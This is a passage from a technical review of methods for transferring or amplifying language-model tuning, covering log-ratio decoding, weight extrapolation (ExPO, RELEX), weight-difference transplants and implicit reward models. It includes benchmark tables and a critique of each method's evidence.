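| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.2% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9% | 33.8% | 44.5% | 46.3% |

D²-OPD did best in all three cases, but the limit on distance explains only part of its lead. Without any distance control, it still scored 42.7% in the first case. Fang and colleagues also changed the loss so that students learn from tokens they rarely write themselves. Replacing that loss with the usual one lowered the score by 2.8 points. The teachers were much stronger than the students throughout, so these experiments don't show whether the method helps when the source pair is weak.

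The limit also gives up the link with retraining, because it makes the effective $\lambda$ different at every token.

### Comparing the trained model with the decoder

If training only teaches the target model to reproduce the per-token decoder, the trained model should share the decoder's weaknesses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared decoding with training in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with reinforcement learning in math, code and instruction following, and took four checkpoints from each run. They added each checkpoint's log-ratio to Qwen3-4B-Base at decoding time, and also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on it with Direct-OPD. The two methods scored similarly for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, but decoding did much worse with the earliest code checkpoint. Decoding takes far less compute than training, so they recommend it for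 choosing a source pair.

They also prove that, for a simplified model with one trainable layer, training on the log-ratio converges to the decoder's distribution if the target's features can represent the change in logits.

Wu and colleagues measured how close real training comes to that distribution. The next table gives average per-token KL divergences with Qwen3-8B as the target, measured on text the trained model generated.

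| Source pair | Decoder to original target | Trained to original target | Trained target to decoder | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-RL, Qwen3-4B | 0.107 | 0.098 | 0.014 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-RL, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.353 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 25.9 |
| Skywork-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.229 | 0.094 | 0.230 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.418 | 0.047 | 0.219 | 3.4 |

With a matched pair from the same family, training brought the target very close to the decoder. With the other pairs, the target moved much less than the formula prescribes, but sometimes gained as much or more. The Skywork pair gave the largest gain in the study, yet left the target further from the decoder than from its own starting point. Training may have picked up the consistent part of the log-ratio and missed erratic differences at individual tokens. If so, the target benefited from stopping short of the ideal solution,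 but stopping short also means that the formula doesn't describe the finished model.

Training the target model on text it generates has little advantage in itself over decoding with the log-ratio, because the decoder also applies the log-ratio to text it has just generated. It also doesn't fix the error from normalizing at every token, because the training shortcut has the same effect as that normalization.

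Training does avoid some extreme log-ratios by using only the target's most likely tokens and, in Direct-OPD, only the first part of each response. A decoder can use similar safeguards. Yang and colleagues added a rule that ignores a positive log-ratio when both source models give the token a very low probability. Without this rule, the decoder did worse on code than the small trained model, but with it the decoder did better.

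On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, this improved decoder averaged 33.0%, compared with 31.1% for the model they trained with Direct-OPD. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on the decoder's solutions, after checking them and keeping only the correct ones, gave 36.1%. Across math, code and instruction following, this procedure scored 47.1% and took 14.8 GPU-hours, while a version of Direct-OPD scored 44.7% and took 108.4. Fine-tuning on a larger set of correct math solutions from Qwen3-14B gave only 33.1%. Checking the answers adds information that the log-ratio doesn't contain, so the extra accuracy isn't evidence that the transplant itself became more faithful.

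A user who notices bad behavior from a decoder can lower $\lambda$ or remove the source pair, but after training the behavior is in the model's weights and can't be adjusted this way. Benchmark scores may not reveal the problem in time. When Yang and colleagues trained their small model to follow instructions, its responses became short and repetitive in form while its score kept rising. They noticed this by examining the responses and used an earlier checkpoint as the source.

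## Extrapolating the weights of released models

A model trained on a log-ratio can run alone, but someone has to train it first. Extrapolating weights avoids the training as well. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, proposed a method called ExPO, which takes a released model and the checkpoint it started from, and moves every weight further in the direction that tuning moved it:

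$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \lambda = 1 + \alpha$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. The result is an ordinary model that takes no more time or memory to run than the original. The first version of the paper, from April 2024, called the method weak-to-strong extrapolation. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below come from the 2025 revision.

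### When weights and logits agree

Rescaling multiplies the difference between two models' logits, whereas ExPO multiplies the difference between their weights. The two operations agree if the weight change is small. Let $h(\theta)$ be the logits that a model with weights $\theta$ gives after some fixed text, and let $\Delta$ be the weight change from tuning. A Taylor expansion around the reference model gives

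$$h(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\Delta) \approx h(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 q$$

The term $g$ is the first-order effect of the weight change, and $q$ measures how much that effect varies as the weights change. If $q$ is negligible, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $g = h_{\mathrm{tuned}} - h_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The extrapolated model's logits are then $(1-\lambda)h_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda h_{\mathrm{tuned}}$, which is the per-token decoder's formula. ExPO therefore has the same error as the decoder from normalizing at every token, plus a further error when $q$ is not negligible.

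To second order, the logits from the two methods differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(\lambda-1)\,q$. The difference is zero at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and at most $q/8$ in size between them. It grows to $q$ at $\lambda = 2$ and $45q$ at $\lambda = 10$. Suppose a logit is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, and tuning raises each to 1.1. The logit rises from 1 to 1.21. At $\lambda = 2$, scaling the logit change gives 1.42 and scaling the weight changes gives 1.44. At $\lambda = 10$, the results are 3.1 and 4.

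Real networks contain many such products, because each layer multiplies its weights by an input that tuning has also changed. Wang and colleagues measured the resulting second-order term in one layer during reinforcement learning and found it very small. Most of the change in the layer's output came from changes in its input, accumulated over earlier layers. Their measurement covers the weight changes that training produced, and is weaker evidence about extrapolating far beyond them.

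Zheng and colleagues applied the expansion to a model's overall quality instead of its logits. They argued that if quality rises from the reference model to the tuned one, it should keep rising a little further along the same line. As evidence that the weight changes are small, they found that supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights of the public model Zephyr-7B-DPO about 28 times as far as DPO did afterwards. They also checked that models partway between reference and tuned models had intermediate reward scores. That check is easy to pass, since the second-order error is smallest there. A first-order expansion also has no maximum, so it can't predict where the improvement will stop.

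### Which combination works better

Liu and colleagues found that combining weights takes less compute than combining logits but is less effective, judging by MT-Bench scores for Zephyr-7B with $\lambda$ from 0 to 2.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for reinforcement learning on math problems. They extrapolated from the first 15 to 20% of a 500-step run and compared the results with the finished run. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark, and its last column is their own method, RELEX, which also extrapolates weights.

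| Model | Before training | Full run | Extrapolated logits | Extrapolated weights | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 81.8% | 87.2% | 87.4% |

Extrapolating weights closed 87 to 95% of the gap to the full run, compared with 54 to 72% for extrapolating logits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, extrapolated logits beat continued training. The length of the extrapolation may explain some of the disagreement. Extrapolating from step 75 to step 500 requires a $\lambda$ of about 6.7, and at that strength, extreme log-ratios for rare tokens can do a lot of damage.

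Extrapolating the logits is the more direct way to imitate a lower $\beta$, because the formula for the ideal tuned model is written in terms of probabilities. But training changes the weights, and if it moves them in a straight line, extrapolating the weights reproduces a longer run exactly, including the second-order effects that extrapolating the logits misses. MT-Bench and MATH scores can't show which method comes closer to the lower-$\beta$ model or to the longer run, because neither test compares the models' probabilities.

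### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. Developers had tuned five of them with DPO, two with repeated rounds of DPO, and five with reinforcement learning. For each model, the researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 1.1 to 1.5 on 1,000 instructions and kept the value that produced the highest-scoring responses under a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for five of the twelve models.

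| Model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 13.2% | 14.0% | 7.02 | 7.06 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 21.2% | 25.7% | 7.79 | 8.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, repeated DPO | 36.0% | 37.8% | 8.08 | 8.45 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.17 | 5.26 |
| InternLM2 20B | 24.9% | 27.2% | 8.13 | 8.26 |

All twelve models improved on both tests. Their length-corrected win rates rose by about 2 points on average, and Tülu 2 70B gained the most, at 4.5 points. On MT-Bench, eight of the twelve gained less than 0.1 points, and the largest gain was 0.37.

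AI systems made every judgment in this experiment, from the choice of $\lambda$ to the benchmark scores. If these systems share a bias, such as a bias toward long answers, choosing $\lambda$ with one of them will raise the scores from the others. Without the correction for length, the average AlpacaEval gain was 4.4 points, about twice the corrected gain.

In a further test, extrapolation raised the reward score for 13 of 14 models trained with seven other preference-tuning methods. This is weaker evidence, because the same reward model and instructions were used both to choose $\lambda$ and to compute the final scores.

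None of these models has a version retrained with a weaker penalty. The results suggest that many released models are tuned less strongly than the versions AI judges would rate highest, but they don't suggest that ExPO produces the same model as retraining would.

### Extrapolating from partial training

In a more controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues repeated the training of Zephyr-7B-DPO and stopped it early. Full training was a single pass over the data, so 20% of the steps means 20% of the data. They again used the reward model to choose $\lambda$, but from a wider range. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates and the average number of tokens per response on the 1,000 instructions used to choose $\lambda$.

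| Share of training | Win rate before | Best $\lambda$ | Win rate after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% | 262 | 541 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% | 294 | 567 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% | 407 | 594 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% | – | – |

The model trained on 20% of the data reached 21.3% after extrapolation, compared with 17.3% for the model trained on all of it. Training the 20% model and searching for $\lambda$ took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the full run. An earlier version of the paper tested whether the 1,000 extra instructions explained the advantage. Training the 20% model further on those instructions and their preference labels raised its reward score from 4.37 to only 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08.

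However, the extrapolated model is a poor prediction of the fully trained one. If training had moved the weights in a straight line at a constant speed, $\lambda = 5$ would have turned the 20% model into the finished model. The best value was 3.5, and the resulting model scored 4 points higher than the fully trained one. If extrapolation is interpreted as rescaling, $\lambda = 3.5$ would correspond to lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to about 0.003, but the experiment includes no run with that $\beta$.

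Extrapolating with ExPO raised the 20% model's reward score from 4.37 to 6.08, more than training it harder did. Doubling the learning rate raised the score to 5.20, and going over the data twice raised it to 4.93. These more heavily trained models also gained less from extrapolation, and after three passes there was no gain. Even with the same data and reference model, the result of extrapolation depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With AdaGrad, the 20% model scored only 3.42 before extrapolation but 6.25 at $\lambda = 16$. RMSprop gave the best score before extrapolation, 4.88, and one of the worst afterwards, 5.08.

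### Longer responses and other side effects

Extrapolation almost doubled the length of the 20% model's responses. People and AI judges often prefer longer answers, and in this training data the preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. A model can learn from such data to favor length itself. Extrapolation amplifies this tendency along with everything else the model learned, and here the responses became far longer than the preferred examples. With larger values of $\lambda$, the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop.

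To test the effect of length bias, Zheng and colleagues sorted the data so that training began with the pairs in which the preferred response was longer by the widest margin. After 10% of the steps, this model had a reward score of 4.62, against 3.59 for one trained on randomly chosen data, and its responses averaged 770 tokens. But ExPO raised its score only to 4.69, at $\lambda = 1.2$, while raising the other model's to 5.82. After 40% of the steps on the sorted data, ExPO gave no improvement. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the bias had turned the weight change away from the direction of real improvement. The bias may also have already produced gains that extrapolation would otherwise have delivered, since the reward model seems to give long responses higher scores too.

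Extrapolation usually further weakened the skills that preference tuning had weakened. For the partially trained models, DPO raised TruthfulQA scores and lowered GSM8K scores, and extrapolation moved both further in the same direction. An earlier version of the paper also gives GSM8K scores for the twelve released models, with extrapolation lowering accuracy from 67.3% to 59.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 62.6% to 59.4% for Tülu 2 70B.

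Zephyr-7B-beta's GSM8K accuracy, however, rose from 11.4% to 27.3% at a $\lambda$ of only 1.1. Preference tuning had greatly lowered this accuracy, so a further step in the same direction should have lowered it more. A 10% larger weight change is unlikely to have more than doubled the model's arithmetic ability. It may have changed how the model presented its answers, so that the scoring program recognized more of them.

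### Pairs for which extrapolation failed

ExPO usually failed when the reference was a pretrained model and the tuned model came from supervised fine-tuning. Some of the resulting models could hardly end a response or inserted special tokens in the wrong places. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight change, which makes the first-order approximation invalid. The shape of the training path may also matter, because the overall direction of a curved path is a poor predictor of where it will go next. Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's value over a training run. The line explained around 80% of the variation for a typical weight in reinforcement learning, but only about 40% in supervised fine-tuning.

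They suspect that the straighter path comes from noise. Reinforcement learning scores a whole response by its final answer, so it often rewards wrong steps and penalizes right ones. These errors mostly cancel over many responses, so only the most common patterns move the weights steadily in one direction. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median share explained from 43% to as much as 58%, which supports this account but leaves most of the difference unexplained.

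Storm-7B, which was trained with three rounds of DPO, collapsed even at $\lambda = 1.1$. Zheng and colleagues think it had overfitted to the reward model used in its training. Developers who don't know how a model was trained can't assume a small step is safe.

### Predicting the rest of a reinforcement learning run

ExPO needs only two checkpoints. Developers who run their own training have many more, and RELEX uses all of them:

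1. For each weight matrix, it records the total change from the starting model after every step.
2. It finds the single direction that accounts for most of these changes.
3. It measures how far the matrix has moved in that direction at each step and fits a straight line to the distances.
4. It extends the line to a later step and moves the matrix to the predicted position.

Using one direction discards much of the random movement between steps, which a line through two checkpoints would include in the trend. With 15% of the training run, RELEX matched full training on MATH for the two smaller models, and with 20% it came within 1.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Across six math benchmarks, the three models averaged 30.0%, 43.0% and 46.2% with RELEX, compared with 28.4%, 42.3% and 47.1% with full training.

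Most of the improvement on MATH came early in training, though, which makes these matches less impressive. For the smallest model, RELEX used the first 75 steps to predict the weights at step 100, and those weights already scored 67.8%, 84% of the way to the full run's score. Predicting step 500 instead added 3.8 points. Wei and colleagues also trained until accuracy leveled off, where many different sets of weights give nearly the same score.

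The prediction became unreliable at longer distances, and the number of observed steps had a large and inconsistent effect. The table gives MATH accuracy at three predicted steps.

| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
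| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Observing more steps helped the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt the 4-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues infer that the main direction is more constant in some models than in others, and they recommend choosing the number of observed steps by experiment. Needing these experiments makes the method less useful for prediction.

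Extrapolation can misjudge how far the weights will move even when it gets the direction right. Wei and colleagues report that a straight line explained over 98% of the variation in distance for most matrices. But if the distance grew with the square root of time, a straight line fitted to the whole run would still explain 96%. In that case, a line drawn from the start through the point 15% of the way through the run would reach 2.6 times the true final distance. A good linear fit over a finished run therefore isn't enough to show that the final distance can be predicted from the early part of the run.

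Wang and colleagues saw a similar limit with two-checkpoint extrapolation. When they extrapolated from the starting model and the checkpoint at step 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until about step 900, or $\lambda = 3$, and then declined. To overcome this limit, they alternated short periods of real training with extrapolation, so that each period of training could correct the direction. With 20 steps of training followed by 100 of extrapolation, a model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100.

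### Adding a weight difference to another model

The weight version of a transplant adds $\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to a target model's weights, which requires stricter conditions than adding logits. All three models must have weight matrices of the same shapes, so a small model's tuning can't be transplanted to a larger one. The weight change must also affect the target as it did the reference model. This may hold approximately for models descended from the same pretrained model, but there is no reason to expect it for unrelated models.

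Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (*Reasoning Vectors*, 2025) tried this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At each size, they took two public models trained on GSM8K problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO. They subtracted the supervised model's weights from the GRPO model's and added the difference to the official instruction-tuned model of the same size. The paper is unclear about whether the GRPO model started from the supervised one. If it didn't, adding the difference also subtracts the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In the table, BigBench Hard is a set of logic and reasoning tasks, and HumanEval tests programming.

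| Benchmark | 1.5B | With difference | With difference and prompt | 7B | With difference | With difference and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| BigBench Hard | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

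The prompt was an instruction to think step by step. Zbeeb and colleagues did not report the original models' scores with it, so only the columns without the prompt isolate the effect of the weights. In those columns, GSM8K scores rose by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. BigBench Hard scores rose much more, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model started so low that it may often have answered in a form the scoring didn't accept.

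The smaller model scored highest on GSM8K with a scaling factor of 1, reaching 50.0%, compared with 47.2% at 0.5 and 48.1% at 1.5. This agrees with the theory, although every score comes from a single run. Subtracting the difference lowered accuracy to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference carries reasoning ability, but they did not test how much a random change of the same size would lower accuracy. They also had no instruction-tuned model trained directly with GRPO on GSM8K, so it is unknown how much of the gain from direct training the transfer recovered.

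Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, tested random changes and moved the weight difference further from its source. They used reinforcement learning to train text-only models on math, then added the weight changes to the language parts of three models that answer questions about images. Before adding the changes, their method, Selective-RL, uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix of weight changes into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. It keeps only the largest pattern and scales it up to the size of the whole update. RELEX instead keeps one direction of movement over time, but allows that direction to be any matrix.

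The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the model that gained most. Both versions also moved its weights slightly toward the text model's weights from before reinforcement learning. On its own, this step lowered accuracy a little.

| Benchmark | Original | With full update | With largest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 75.0% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| MathVerse | 42.0% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
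| MathVision | 37.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| DynaMath | 65.0% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| MMStar | 54.8% | 55.9% | 59.7% |

The largest pattern beat the full update in 12 of 15 comparisons across the three models and lost the other three by less than half a point each. The gains were smaller for the other two models. On MathVista, for example, it beat the full update by 3.1 points on a Llama 3 model and 1.4 on a Mistral model.

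The direction of the change mattered. Random patterns of the same size lowered the Qwen model's MathVista accuracy to 74.1% on average, and the smallest patterns in the update lowered it to 73.1%. Keeping the 16 largest patterns gave 78.3%, less than keeping only one. In the source model, the largest patterns alone preserved 97% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH. The remaining patterns therefore contributed little to the source model's gain and reduced accuracy when added to the Qwen model.

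Ji and colleagues chose a scaling factor of 0.05 by validation, far below the factor of 1 that the theory of transplanting implies. At 0.2, the full update already left the Qwen model slightly worse than it started. The effect of size is also hard to explain in detail. Enlarging the largest patterns gave the middle half of them an effective factor between about 0.09 and 0.15. A single factor for all of them should have been able to do nearly as well, but Ji and colleagues chose 0.5 by validation and got 78.5% instead of 81.0%.

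Ji and colleagues did not train the image models directly with the same reinforcement learning, so we can't say what share of the gains from retraining their method achieves. The method discards most of the update and applies the rest at a twentieth of its size, so it is no longer meant to imitate retraining.

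## What measurements of the log-ratio show

Researchers have also measured the log-ratio without using it to produce text or another model. Some have treated it as a reward function and counted how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. Others have compared tuned models with their references token by token to find where tuning changes the predictions.

### Ranking the better of two responses

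The usual alternative to the implicit reward is an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that turns its internal representation of a finished response into a single score. It can learn from the same comparisons as a DPO model, using the same Bradley–Terry loss. Ranking accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which a reward gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

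*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of implicit and explicit reward models. It trained both kinds on one preference dataset at a time, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the same dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

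A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), shows a larger difference. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit model of similar size, ranked 70.0% correctly, and an older explicit model based on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 64.7%. The models were trained on different data, so the type of reward may not be the main cause of the difference.

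### An explanation that fails

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward from the same initial models, with the same data and loss, so that only the way of computing the score differed.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank responses well even when the model cannot write good ones. This undercuts the first explanation they examined for the gap, the common view that DPO has the harder task because its model must learn to write good responses, while an explicit reward model only has to recognize them. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, and training triples the probability of every correct answer. Correct answers then have a log-ratio of 1.1 and wrong ones have a log-ratio of almost exactly 0, so the ranking is perfect. The model still writes a correct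 answer only three times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this by training Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but the model behind the implicit reward failed to write a single correct route.

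An implicit reward also differs from an explicit one in that it adds up scores from every token, including those in the middle of a response, and subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Experiments that trained explicit models on intermediate tokens and removed the reference from implicit ones ruled out both differences as explanations for the gap.

### Dependence on particular words

Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words of a response. Their theory assumes that training changes only the last layer of the network. Let $h$ be the internal representation of a response. After one training step on a preferred response and a rejected one, an explicit model's score for some other response changes in proportion to

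$$\langle h_{\mathrm{other}},\; h_{\mathrm{preferred}} - h_{\mathrm{rejected}} \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains too.

An implicit reward, by contrast, does not generalize to unseen tokens in the simplest case, where every training response is a single token. The last layer has one vector $u_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $u_v$ and $h$. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected tokens, and the softmax normalizers cancel from that difference. Each training step therefore changes only the vectors of those two tokens. Tokens that never appeared in training keep their old logits, so they all have the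 same log-ratio. After training on "Yes" over "No", the implicit reward still cannot rank "Sure" against "Nope", and its accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts.

Accuracy on new wordings can fall below 50% for longer responses. Raising the probability of a preferred word lowers the probability of other words that fit the same context, often synonyms. Paraphrasing can therefore lower the reward of a preferred response and raise that of a rejected one.

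Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts asking a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. This is an extreme case, because training on eight fixed responses made it unusually easy to rely on individual words.

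The next table shows results from more realistic tests, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a dataset of general requests, and RewardMATH contains solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
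| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General requests and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward trained on math did little better than guessing on math from another dataset, while the explicit one did well. But the implicit reward trained on general requests scored 10 points higher than the explicit one on math and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this. Lin and colleagues had also found that implicit rewards did worse on new kinds of prompts, so the evidence on changes of subject is mixed.

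### What poor ranking means for a transplant

In a transplant, a small source pair scores text that a larger model writes. The larger model may solve the same problem in different words, and implicit rewards handle that kind of change badly. In the closest test of this, Lin and colleagues had two Llama 3 8B models answer UltraFeedback prompts, used GPT-4 to choose the better responses, and scored the responses with rewards trained on Gemma 2B. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one on both models' responses.

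One reply is that ranking accuracy need not predict the quality of generated text. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy isn't all that matters, and their Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that a model can rank almost perfectly while being unable to generate a Hamiltonian cycle. It also seems possible for a model to rank poorly but generate well. If a log-ratio favors "Sure" but gives no credit to "Of course", it will rank some good responses too low, but a decoder using it will write "Sure", which is no worse for the reader.

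A transplant imitates retraining well if its log-ratio matches the one that direct tuning would have given the larger model, regardless of how accurately it predicts human preferences. If DPO would have made the larger model depend on particular words too, a faithful transplant should have the same flaw.

This reply is weaker when the log-ratio has to score whole passages, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' search method. Lin and colleagues tested a similar use. They took a Gemma 2B model that they had already tuned with DPO and ran two more rounds of DPO on new responses, labeled with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one, so better ranking did produce a better model here. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless improved much stronger models by ranking passages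 with a weak pair's log-ratio, so modest accuracy can still be useful.

Explicit reward models aren't a neutral standard either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's scores depend on its base model, even when the preference data and training process are identical. When scoring one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". This is a problem for transplants between model families, because the target might have learned a different reward from the same data.

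Christian and colleagues also computed log-ratios for every token in the vocabulary and found that many of the largest belonged to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. Suppose one token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, and another's rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The first token has a log-ratio of 9.2 and the second only 0.69. After weighting, their scores are about 0.00000005 and 0.21.

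To test the correction, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favor ten words related to authority. The weighted score identified these words better than any other measure they tried. A transplant with a moderate scaling factor has some of the same protection, because the decoder multiplies the ratio by the target model's probability.

### Where a transplant changes the text

Mitchell and colleagues reported that in emulated fine-tuning, most tokens barely change and a few change greatly. Their evidence is a single answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower. The transplanted model's next-token probabilities differed greatly from the small tuned model's at only a few positions, one of them in the calorie count. Both models include the small pair's tuning, so this comparison shows the effect of adding a larger base model rather than where the tuning itself acts.

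Liu and colleagues measured how proxy-tuning changed the token probabilities of Llama 2 13B. While the proxy-tuned model wrote its answers, they recorded how much more probability it gave to its most likely token than the untuned 13B model did. For math problems, they compared the two sides of each equation. The average increase was 0.131 on the left side, where the model has to choose the correct calculation, such as 16 − 3, and 0.056 on the right side, where only one value is correct.

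For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues listed the ten words whose probability rose most, among words that appeared at least 100 times. The list includes "There", most often from "There is no scientific"; "common", from "is a common myth"; "provide", from "I cannot provide"; and "Additionally". They conclude that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge.

The design of these measurements partly favors that conclusion. After "16 − 3 =", the untuned model might already give 13 a probability of 0.95, so tuning could add at most 0.05. The increase on the right side may therefore be smaller only because there was less room for one. The list of words also omits those that appeared fewer than 100 times, including most names, dates and technical terms.

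A change in probability is also different from a log-ratio. A rise from 0.50 to 0.63 adds 0.13 to the probability and has a log-ratio of 0.23, while a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.04 but has a log-ratio of 1.6. The first change is larger by Liu and colleagues' measure, but the second would matter more if someone rescaled the tuning.

### Newer measurements on reasoning models

More recent studies have examined models trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions of it: SimpleRL, which used GRPO, and DAPO, which used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. They ran the original model and each trained model on the trained model's answers to AIME 2024 problems. The next-token probabilities were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

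*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four pairs of Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The trained model's most likely token differed from the original's at only 1 to 4% of positions. *ReMiT* (2026) also reports modest differences in log-probability for most tokens and large ones for a few.

Supervised fine-tuning changes more tokens. Meng and colleagues found much more widespread differences after supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), the supervised model chose the base model's top token at 78.9% of positions and a token outside the base model's top three at 5.5%, while GRPO changed less.

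Meng and colleagues tested whether the few large differences mattered by letting one model write and replacing its token with the other model's wherever their probabilities differed strongly. The table shows how many replacements per response one model needed to roughly match the other's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model writing | Source of replacements | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
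|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

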